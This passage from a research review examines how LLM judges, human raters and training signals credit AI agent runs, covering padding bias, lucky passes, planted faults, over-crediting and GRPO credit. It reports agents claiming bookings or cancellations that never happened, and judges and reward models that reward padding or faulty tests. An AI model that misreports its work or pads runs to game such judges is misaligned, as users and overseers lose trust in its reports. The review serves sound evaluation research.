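A cleaner approach is to apply the padding test for single answers to whole runs. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes such a test. It starts with a correct run, for example one in which an agent looks up the weather in Paris with a single tool call. Software appends redundant repeats of earlier steps. The judge then compares the original with the padded copy, twice, with the order swapped the second time. The result is a simple share:

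trajectory-length bias = judgments that prefer the padded run / all judgments on such pairs

The two runs differ only in the padding, so a preference for the padded one can't reflect better decisions. The software can show the judge the tool calls alone or together with the agent's thoughts. Comparing the judge's preferences under the two formats would reveal whether seeing the thoughts makes padding more persuasive.

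The share is hard to interpret by itself. A judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0%, and one that sees no difference and guesses scores about 50%, though neither favors padding. A judge that scores 30% might have chosen the shorter run the other 70% of the time or declared ties. Reporting how often the judge chose the shorter run, as Soumik did for single answers, would distinguish these cases.

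KC also folds the bias into an overall reliability score. In the version for text answers, the score is multiplied by

1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1)

where v is the share of judgments that prefer the padded answer. At v = 0.75 the judge loses 35% of its score. At v = 0.4 it loses nothing, although it has chosen the worse answer in two judgments out of five. A developer worried about padding should therefore look at v itself.

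Appending repeats to the end of a run also makes the waste easy to spot. In real runs, unnecessary steps sit between useful ones and rarely match them word for word. The repeated calls must also be harmless, like looking up the weather, because a judge would be right to object to a run that books a flight twice.

KC reports no results for agent runs. Its published results come from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, comparing text answers in four languages, with ten reference answers per language. The judge preferred the padded answer in only 3 of 40 judgments in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). These figures can't be applied to agent runs, where the padding consists of actions instead of sentences.

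### Judges can spot repetition when asked

A judge could reward unnecessary steps because it fails to notice they are unnecessary. This seems unlikely for the crudest kind of waste, needlessly repeated actions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 18 judges on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing agent runs. Experts had labelled whether each agent repeated actions unnecessarily. Four of the judges were general language models, and the other 14 were "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing any text. The judges read the goal, a text version of the final page, and the web address, action and shortened reasoning at each step.

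Subramanian measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's flagged runs that the experts had also flagged) with recall (the share of the experts' flagged runs that the judge also flagged). The scores ranged from 75% to 90%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. On the same runs, no judge scored above 36% at detecting unintended side effects.

How good an F1 score of 85% is depends on how common repetition was. If a share p of the runs are repetitive, a judge that flags every run scores 2p / (1 + p), which is 67% when half the runs are repetitive and 82% when 70% are. Subramanian doesn't give p. The result for Kev-4B, a small decision model that outputs a probability of repetition, is more informative because it doesn't depend on p. Given one repetitive run and one non-repetitive run, Kev-4B would assign the higher probability to the repetitive one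 93% of the time.

Repeated actions are probably the easiest waste to detect, because the same action appears more than once in the record. A search that is new but pointless can't be spotted this way. Subramanian also asked about repetition in a separate question from whether the agent had succeeded, and did not test whether repetition raised or lowered a judge's overall opinion of a run. A judge may recognise that an agent has tried the same thing five times and still regard this as persistence, so judges could detect repetition well and still have the effort bias that Wang and colleagues describe.

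### What people count as wasted effort

*RideWay* shows which extra steps people object to when they are told to look for detours. Its 58 tasks involve booking rides in Chinese, and agents have 26 tools for steps such as finding addresses and matching drivers. People played the agent's role to establish how much work each task needs. The median number of tool calls and messages they used was the reference, and anything an agent did beyond it counted as extra.

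The researchers fitted a cost to 320 human comparisons:

cost = 0.1235 × extra tool calls + 0.2448 × extra turns

A turn is a message to the user. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in penalty between two runs into the chance that an annotator will call the run with the lower penalty more efficient. That chance is 77% if one run has five extra turns and the other has none, and 65% if the difference is five extra tool calls. The penalty for an extra turn is about twice that for an extra call (2.01 times, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96). This makes sense from a passenger's point of view, because passengers have to answer a needless question but don't notice a needless database lookup.

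The researchers then tested the formula on comparisons from 14 new tasks. Leaving out ties, the results were:

| How the two runs differ | Pairs | Formula agrees with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| More than three extra turns | 41 | 100% |
| One to three extra turns | 12 | 58% |
| Tool calls only | 22 | 50% |

Annotators chose the run with fewer calls in 11 of the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, and the run with more calls in the other 11. When a second annotator labelled 23 such pairs, the two annotators agreed on 78% of them, so they were responding to something other than the number of calls.

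The researchers examined the 11 pairs where the annotator preferred the run with more calls. In every case, the additional calls were mostly useful checks. For example, one agent planning a sightseeing trip made 28 calls while its rival made 20, but it used 18 of its calls to compare travel times between stops before choosing a route. These votes are therefore not evidence that people reward effort for its own sake. They also show that a penalty on every tool call would work badly, because it would penalize the better planner.

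In another of the 11 pairs, the passenger had asked for a male driver and a no-smoking car, then changed the pickup time. One agent made 10 calls and reapplied these preferences to the new booking, while the other made 5 and dropped them. The annotator chose the first agent as more efficient, although the instructions limited the judgment to avoidable detours. So the quality of the result can still affect the answer to a narrow question about efficiency. Most pairs had only one annotator, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about how much a booking agent should ask.

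### Do citations win votes?

Most people who vote on AI systems get no instructions about efficiency. The closest large set of such votes is on answers from models that can search the web. These voters compared answers instead of whole runs, but the citations in the answers are a visible sign of work.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from a public website where two anonymous models answer the same question. Answers with more citations tended to win. The normalised number of citations had a Bradley–Terry coefficient of 0.209, so for otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit lead raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

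For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so both were associated with almost the same advantage. This is consistent with voters noticing that an answer has sources but not opening them.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is purely correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have covered more ground, and voters may have liked them for that. Reasoning models generally won more votes than comparable models without reasoning even though they cited fewer sources, so voters were not simply counting references.

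Researchers judging answers about scientific literature behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) found that its voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the claims, and that they had a weaker preference for length (coefficient 0.141). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, adjusting for length and for how much unique content each answer contained. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's, but 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations.

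With diversity held constant, a higher count largely means citing the same sources again, which is close to padding, so the second figure doesn't show that researchers dislike references. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. These raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Expertise may explain why these voters differ from the public, but so may the statistical adjustments, because *Search Arena*'s figures don't separate the number of citations from their diversity.

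Hou and colleagues ran four language models as judges on the same pairs. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges and by 1.8 points with the researchers. Skywork's judge, the only one trained as a reward model, penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, while the effect for the other three was small or undetectable. None of the four could open the sources, so they could rate an irrelevant reference as highly as a well-chosen one.

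### "Which is better?" and "which is more efficient?"

None of these studies shows which of two agent runs people prefer when one contains more waste and they are asked only which is better. The people who checked Plan-RewardBench's labels followed a rubric, *RideWay*'s annotators looked for detours, and *Search Arena*'s voters could use their own standards but compared answers.

The wording of the question matters because raters can notice wasted steps without counting them against the agent. Suppose two agents book the same ride, one in 10 steps and the other in 20. Nearly everyone would say the first was more efficient. Asked which was better, some might call it a tie because the result was the same, and others might pick the second because it looked more careful. A reward model trained on answers to the broader question could learn to favour long runs even if every rater could spot the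 waste. How much the wording changes raters' answers is unknown. In the delivery game described earlier, asking about better decision-making instead of preference made no significant difference, although the groups were small.

Asking every rater about efficiency would create a different problem. *RideWay* warns that an efficiency measure can discourage an agent from asking a question the user would have welcomed. The paper therefore gives failed runs a score of zero and recommends using the measure alongside checks of correctness, safety and user satisfaction.

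An experiment could measure the gap between judgments of efficiency and quality. Researchers would add padding steps to successful runs and show all raters the same pairs, each containing an original run and its padded version. They would randomly assign each rater to say either which run is more efficient or which is better, with ties allowed. If the efficiency group picks the shorter run and the quality group calls the pair a tie, raters can see the waste and don't mind it. If the quality group instead picks the longer run, raters are rewarding effort. If the efficiency group can't identify the more efficient run, raters need better tools for reading the record before any change of wording will help. The same design works for LLM judges, with the question in the prompt.

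## Do evaluators notice a good result from a bad process or from chance?

A coding agent might fix a bug by trying one edit after another until the tests pass. This is a weak-process success, meaning that the agent succeeded although its steps were disordered, wasteful or unverified. A booking agent might pick the less reliable of two tools and still get the booking. This is a chance success, because the agent passed up a better option and happened to succeed anyway. Either kind can occur without the other. An agent that can keep retrying may be almost certain to succeed, however messy its steps, and an agent can pick the wrong tool in one tidy step and succeed by luck.

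An evaluator that sees only the final result can't tell whether it came from a bad process or from chance. LLM judges that see every step can catch breaches of a written procedure, at least when researchers have planted the breaches and told the judges to look for them. There is less evidence on whether evaluators notice chance. In the best experiment, which studied the lessons that agents write for themselves, bad luck counted against good decisions, but good luck barely helped bad ones.

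### Messy runs that pass the tests

Benchmarks for coding agents usually record only whether the final code passes a set of tests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined how agents produced their code. They collected 2,614 runs in which eight models tried to fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source software projects. Their method needs at least five passing runs per task, which left 47 of the 60 tasks, with 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones.

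Software labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then merges several other passing runs of the same task into a map of routes that worked, and gives the run a score out of 100. Up to 65 points depend on how closely the run resembles the map, and passing the tests adds 10. The remaining 25 are for coherence, which works roughly like this:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

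Going from exploring to editing is a forward move, and returning from checking to exploring is a backward one. Suppose a run of twelve moves has six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries. Its coherence is 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5, which earns half of the 25 points.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70 and a "Lucky Pass" if it scores below 47. By this measure 229 of the passing runs (20.2%) were Ideal and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes, with the rest in between. The models differed widely, and ranking them by the average score of their passing runs changed every model's position:

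| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky Passes, share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
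| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o rises five places. Solving easier tasks doesn't explain the rise, since the order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once. Leaving out failed runs doesn't explain it either. When the average covers every run, GPT-4o still ranks third without the 10 points for passing and fourth with them.

### How much luck is in a "Lucky Pass"?

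The 10.7% depends on the cutoff of 47. Sahoo and colleagues found that this value best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a success that scores like a failure. However, they found the cutoff using one scoring formula and applied it to scores from another. The second formula gives every passing run 10 points for having passed, so a run needs only 37 points for its process to avoid the label. Without that bonus, the same cutoff would have labeled more runs as Lucky Passes.

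The Lucky share also depends on the maps, which come from runs known only to have passed. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the passing runs was a Lucky Pass. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the maps from a fixed random choice of runs by other models, the Lucky share was 8.3%, and removing Lucky Passes from those maps raised it to 9.2%. The share is therefore fairly stable, but similarity to earlier successful runs is a questionable standard for an agent that solves a task in a new way. In one run labelled Lucky, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix, but matched only 11% of the map's steps. The researchers classified 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid but unusual solutions. Leaving these out lowers the overall Lucky share to 9.4%.

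The other categories show how varied the label is:

- In 42 runs, the agent kept trying things until something worked.
- In 41, it seemed to make only part of the fix, and the tests did not cover the rest.
- In 19, it made a quick fix and stopped without checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these.
- In 5, all by GPT-4.1, it explored at great length. One of these agents had its one-line fix in place and tested by step 43, then carried on for 57 more steps.

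Software assigned the categories from the same structural signals, and no one ran a wider set of tests on the 41 apparently partial fixes, so some of them may be complete.

None of this measures how much a success depended on chance. Suppose an agent tries fixes blindly, each with a 30% chance of working, and has time for six. It will succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶), so its success involves little luck even though its process is poor. An orderly agent that guesses correctly between two plausible fixes could be rated Ideal, even though it was lucky. Only rerunning the agent from the decisive step could show how lucky a pass was.

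The score may also reward visible effort. Coverage of the map's steps and kinds of step accounts for 43 of the 100 points, and extra steps can raise that part of the score but rarely lower it. Ideal runs had higher rates than Lucky Passes of both going back over the same ground (48% against 18%) and redundant steps (57% against 25%). Sahoo and colleagues attribute similar differences between passing and failing runs to the length and thoroughness of Ideal runs. Thoroughness may deserve credit, but measures of process quality, like LLM judges, need to be tested for whether padding raises the score.

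### Flagging a fault without detecting it

AgentLens scores runs with fixed rules, so it can't show whether an LLM judge would notice a bad process. Testing that requires runs with known faults. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that handles every case correctly. The script identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, then issues the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. Mohammadi made each faulty run by inserting one fault into a correct run. The full set has 400 runs, with 50 for each of six fault types and 100 clean runs.

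In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or referral. For example, an agent might refund the correct amount without first checking eligibility. Such a success comes from a weak process and is also close to chance, because an agent that never checks is right only when the customer happens to be eligible.

One judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

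The judge can appear to detect a fault that isn't visible in the request or reply, because it also flagged many clean runs. It flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, including 13 of the 17 full-price refunds (76%). If a fault is inserted only into refunds like these, the judge reads the same request and reply as before and flags them at the same rate, so it appears to detect 76% of the faults. If the fault is spread evenly over all the clean runs, the apparent detection rate is 33%. The rate depends on which runs receive the fault, and the fault has no effect on the verdict.

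Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the full-price refunds, the flag rate was 76% for both faulty and clean runs, a difference of 0. A perfect judge would flag every faulty run and no clean ones, for a difference of +1.00. Subtracting matters because a judge that flags almost everything will also catch most faulty runs. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run.

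The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or referral and only 45% of those that did not. Without the clean originals, this difference could also be mistaken for evidence of outcome bias, in which a judge forgives a bad process when the result is right. Pairing the faulty versions with their originals lowers the figures to +0.39 and +0.05. The remaining gap comes entirely from the two fault types that changed the reply. One always made the result wrong and the other never did, so the gap may reflect the type of fault instead of the result.

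### What changes when the judge checks each step

Mohammadi also gave the 14-billion-parameter model the full record and told it to check every step. The table compares its verdicts with those of the judge that saw only the reply. Paired discrimination is in brackets.

| Inserted fault | Judge sees the reply only | Judge checks every step |
|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right result | 43% flagged (0) | 100% flagged (+1.00) |
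| Reply unchanged, wrong result | 73% flagged (0) | 100% flagged (+1.00) |
| Agent stops early | 100% flagged (+0.66) | 96% flagged (+0.96) |
| Agent adds an invented promise to its reply | 50% flagged (+0.16) | 18% flagged (+0.18) |

The judge that checked steps flagged none of the 100 clean runs, and it caught a skipped check even when the result was right. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of an agent's real runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

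The judge often missed invented promises. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though the record showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and called the run clean with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences, the judge flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. Telling a judge to look at the process doesn't guarantee that it will compare the agent's final message with the evidence.

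The two judges differed in what they saw and what they had to do, so Mohammadi varied these separately. Telling the judge to check each step did not change how well it detected the hidden faults if it could see only the reply. When it could see every step but had to report only faults that showed in the reply, its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was +0.69. It flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again when it should have read the policy, a mistake that never changed the result. When told instead to check each step, the same model flagged all 50.

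These results come from one small model that was given a written procedure to check against. Many agent tasks have no such procedure, and real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones. Mohammadi had the same model act as the support agent in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked steps flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in a rerun of the main experiment. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed.

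### Failed runs that read like successes

A judge can also be wrong about the result. In one run from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't match the price, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. A judge with generic instructions passed the run. Passing a failed run, or over-crediting, is more dangerous than failing a good one, which usually only leads to another attempt.

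In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this error by improving the judge's instructions. Their software repeatedly gives a language model some runs that the judge got wrong, along with the true results, and prompts it to write better instructions. The software keeps the version that does best on a separate set of runs. The version selected for τ-bench lists five things to check, including tool errors and whether the agent completed the request.

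The researchers tested both sets of instructions on 62 new runs, of which 52 had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failed runs with the generic instructions and 6 with the new ones. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as roughly half as often. The judge's verdicts differed on only three runs. The new instructions produced the correct verdict each time, but a split that one-sided would arise by chance about one time in four. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the number of failures the judge over-credited barely changed, from 23 to 22 out of 47.

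The result is less encouraging when the successful runs are included. Ten of the 62 runs succeeded, and the judge passed only two of them under each set of instructions. With the generic instructions, it passed 20% of the successes and 17% of the failures, a difference of 3 percentage points. The new instructions widened the difference to 8 points because the judge passed fewer failures. This judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, could hardly tell success from failure with the generic instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a capable judge would benefit from better ones.

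### Lessons written after good and bad luck

To study chance itself, researchers need to know the odds and hold the decision fixed while they vary the result. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, did this for agents that write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next attempt. If an agent writes a lesson against a good decision that happened to fail, bad luck in one run can make the next run worse.

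Nakayashiki created 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of the last few hundred runs, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other only 50% to 70%. For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the agent's previous run, one for each combination of tool (better or worse) and outcome (success or failure). The failures were temporary errors that revealed nothing new about the tool.

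Eleven current models each wrote a lesson from every version, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. The memory item was either the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same decision with the opposite result, or a true but irrelevant fact. The log still favoured the better tool, so if failures were independent, a single failure was not a good reason to abandon it.

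The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool, averaged over all eleven:

| Previous run | With an irrelevant item | With the lesson from that run |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the result affects the rate when the model has the lesson than when it has the irrelevant item. For the better tool, failure raised the rate by 11.5 percentage points with the lesson and by 0.3 points with the irrelevant item, a difference of 11.2 points. The same calculation for a lucky success with the worse tool gives 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

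The lesson did harm only when models also heard about a failure. When they read the same lesson after hearing that the better tool had just succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Some of the lessons that changed a choice gave sensible advice, which was to switch tools after an error during a run. The model applied that advice to its first choice in the next run, before any error had occurred.

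Not all of the 11.2 points are clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. Choosing the worse tool was an error in those tasks, and the effect was +4.2 points. In the other half, without the note, the effect was +18.1 points. A cautious agent might reasonably suspect there that a tool that has just failed is still broken, although the lesson contained no evidence for this beyond what was already in the prompt.

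### Which models carried the bad luck forward

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after using the better one, whether they had the lesson or the irrelevant item. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects (+0.047 and +0.031) that did not pass all the planned statistical tests. For the other six models, the unlucky failure clearly affected later tool choices.

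Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The other replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single neutral set, which also told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed:

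| Model | Standard lesson | With note on decision quality | Single neutral instruction | Irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
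| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither helped every model. The note eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash and made no clear difference for Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3. The neutral instruction helped every model except Mistral Large 4. It used neutral wording and also gave the option to change nothing, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. An agent that has learned to disregard bad luck might also ignore a real warning. This remains untested, because no failure in the study meant that a tool had really broken.

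Two models that almost always ignored bad advice were still misled by their own lessons after a failure. When Nakayashiki gave the models a memory item with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool first, Kimi K3 never followed it, and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 answers.

### Is luck rewarded, or is bad luck punished?

The claim that evaluators reward luck covers two errors. They can give a bad decision too much credit because it succeeded, or a good decision too little because it failed. Either error makes success look better than failure, and people seem to make both, at least in moral judgments. In *Lessons from Luck*, only the unlucky failures had a measurable effect.

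The models in this experiment overreacted to unlucky failures, and an agent that does this will keep abandoning methods that work. Checking an agent's memory for undeserved praise would have missed this problem. That check looks for the opposite error, overrating lucky successes, which leads an agent to keep gambling.

The asymmetry has several possible causes. After a lucky success, the log still contained hundreds of runs showing that the tool was worse, and a lesson that all went well gave the model little reason to disregard them. After a failure, ReasoningBank instructed the model to work out why the run had failed and to prefer concrete recovery procedures, which presupposes that something needed fixing. The improvement under the neutral instruction fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Another possible cause is that the agent in the scripted runs explained its choice only when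 it picked the better tool.

The near-zero result also applies only to agents that have a reliable log. An agent that remembered only its last run might well stick with a tool that had succeeded by luck. Even with the log, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool after a lucky success in 8 of 256 tasks when it had the lesson, and in none when it had the irrelevant item. No one in this experiment scored a run, either. A lesson is loosely a model's judgment of a run, but an LLM judge that gives scores could treat good and bad luck differently. A reward based only on the final result credits every lucky success by design.

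### Do LLM judges show outcome bias?

People rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, as Aiyer and colleagues confirmed with several hundred participants. Some indirect evidence suggests that models trained on human writing do the same, as one might expect. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models of that period, including GPT-4, and one of the experiments was about hindsight and legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki, hindsight had a much larger effect on the models than on people.

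There are two reasons to be cautious about that finding. Almeida and colleagues report that models tended to exaggerate human effects in general, partly because their answers varied less. Psychologists often standardise an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of the answers. If knowing the outcome shifts ratings by one point, the standardised effect is 0.5 when the spread is two points and 2 when it is half a point. A much larger standardised effect therefore need not mean a much larger shift in the rating. The models are also several generations old.

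A judge could show hindsight bias without rating the decision lower. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of estimates, not ratings, that checks whether a model's answer shifts towards the true value once the prompt reveals it. *HindsightBench* (2026) uses "hindsight" in a different sense. It measures whether a model asked to reason as if it were September 2008 draws on what it learned in training about later events. A model could have this problem of leaked knowledge without being swayed by an outcome it is shown.

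The closest standard test of judges is for what *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls fallacy oversight. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which applies the same catalogue of biases to seven LLM judges, describes it as ignoring errors in the reasoning and attending only to whether the final result is correct. Its example is an answer that reaches a true conclusion for an invalid reason, saying that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. A judge that accepts this answer may have been swayed by the correct result or may be unable to spot the bad reasoning. Pairing the same faulty step with a wrong conclusion would separate these explanations, much as clean originals do in Mohammadi's experiment. The test concerns bad reasoning in single answers and doesn't involve chance.

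People's outcome bias may work differently when the decision-maker is a machine. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none, the reverse of the usual pattern. The researchers suspect this is related to people wanting to avoid harms for which no one is responsible. The result is a reason not to assume that findings about surgeons and gamblers apply unchanged to artificial agents. It doesn't show that raters would prefer unlucky agents, because blame isn't a rating of decision quality.

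None of these studies shows an LLM judge an agent's run with all the odds stated, changes only the result, and asks how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey recommended this design for studying people, and the materials for it already exist. Nakayashiki's 256 tasks come with 1,024 scripted runs, in which good and bad decisions each end in both success and failure. A judge could rate the choice of tool in each run, with the log in view. The gap between its ratings of good and bad decisions would show whether it can tell them apart. The gap between its ratings of successes and failures after the same decision would measure its outcome bias. A control without the result would show whether the judge raises its ratings after good luck or lowers them after bad luck.

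## Does training on steps reward contribution better than training on results?

Training on steps is only partly better at rewarding contribution than training on results. Feedback on individual steps can show where a solution went wrong, and in mathematics it helps evaluators pick correct solutions. But step labels usually record whether a step is correct, or whether success is still possible after it, and a padding step can pass both tests without contributing anything. Feedback on results rewards lucky choices, though most of that luck averages out over many runs if the check on the result is sound. Either kind of feedback can also reward length.

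### How GRPO turns results into credit

In outcome supervision, the training signal depends only on the final result. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and a test or a reward model scores each attempt. Every token in attempt i then gets the same credit:

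credit = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely. The group's mean estimates V, the probability of success before the first step. Apart from the division, the credit is therefore the result minus the initial expectation. Pan and Schölkopf showed that this difference is the sum of all the contributions and chance terms in the run, and GRPO gives that whole sum to every step. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use far more samples per task with GRPO than with related methods, because an attempt's credit depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

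The agent in the earlier two-tool example succeeds 90% of the time with tool A and 60% with tool B. If a group has four runs, two with each tool, and the agent succeeds once with A and twice with B, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Run | Reward | GRPO credit | Actual contribution of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 1 | +0.58 | +0.15 |
| A, failure | 0 | −1.73 | +0.15 |
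| B, success | 1 | +0.58 | −0.15 |
| B, success | 1 | +0.58 | −0.15 |

The two runs with A receive −1.15 in total and the two with B receive +1.15, so training on this group makes the agent more likely to pick B, the worse tool.

Such groups are uncommon. With two runs of each tool, B outscores A in about 7% of groups, A outscores B in 55%, and they tie in the other 38%. Averaged over all possible groups, a run with A scores 0.15 above the group's mean and a run with B scores 0.15 below it. These differences are exactly the tools' contributions. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the averages to about +0.33 and −0.33, which still favours A. With eight runs of each tool, B outscores A in only about 4% of groups, and A outscores B in 88%.

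### Luck averages out, but bias does not

This kind of luck is noise that pushes the agent towards B in some groups and too strongly towards A in others, but over many groups the difference in contribution remains. Padding also gets zero credit on average, because idle steps don't affect success. If one of the successful runs with B includes five idle steps, each gets +0.58, while idle steps in a failed run get −1.73, though neither number reflects a contribution.

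This works only if luck is independent from run to run. If tool A's server is down throughout the agent's attempts, every run that uses A fails, and adding more runs to that group doesn't help.

A systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any padded run, and half the runs in each group contain padding. Other things being equal, padded runs then score 0.05 above the group's mean and the rest score 0.05 below it. More runs only make this difference more certain. Training makes padding more common until every run has it. If the bonus grows with length, even longer runs then have the advantage.

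A faulty test can do the same. Suppose the test checks A's output correctly but always passes B's, right or wrong. B's output now passes 100% of the time and A's 90%, so training steadily shifts the agent towards B. As the agent moves from using both tools equally to always using B, its measured success rises from 95% to 100%, while its true success falls from 75% to 60%. A test that passed everything would do less damage, because all runs would score the same and training would change nothing.

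An evaluator that judges decisions by their results will misjudge many individual runs, but training on its scores can still favour the better decision if the agent repeats each task enough times. Repetition does not correct an evaluator's preference for visible effort.

### What step labels measure

Process supervision gives each step its own signal. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label the steps of a model's maths solutions as positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also moved towards the solution.

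That distinction could have exposed a lot of padding. However, the process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels worked best when neutral steps counted as positive. It then picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative. The difference is small, but counting neutral steps as positive gives a correct step full credit even if it doesn't advance the solution.

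In an early phase of the labelling, labellers judged several possible next steps, and the software continued from a positive one or, if there were none, from a neutral one. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Each label in Math-Shepherd, a set of 400,000 automatic labels, estimates how often a step leads to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's developers instead used a yes-or-no label, negative only if all eight continuations failed, and discarded examples where an LLM judge disagreed with it.

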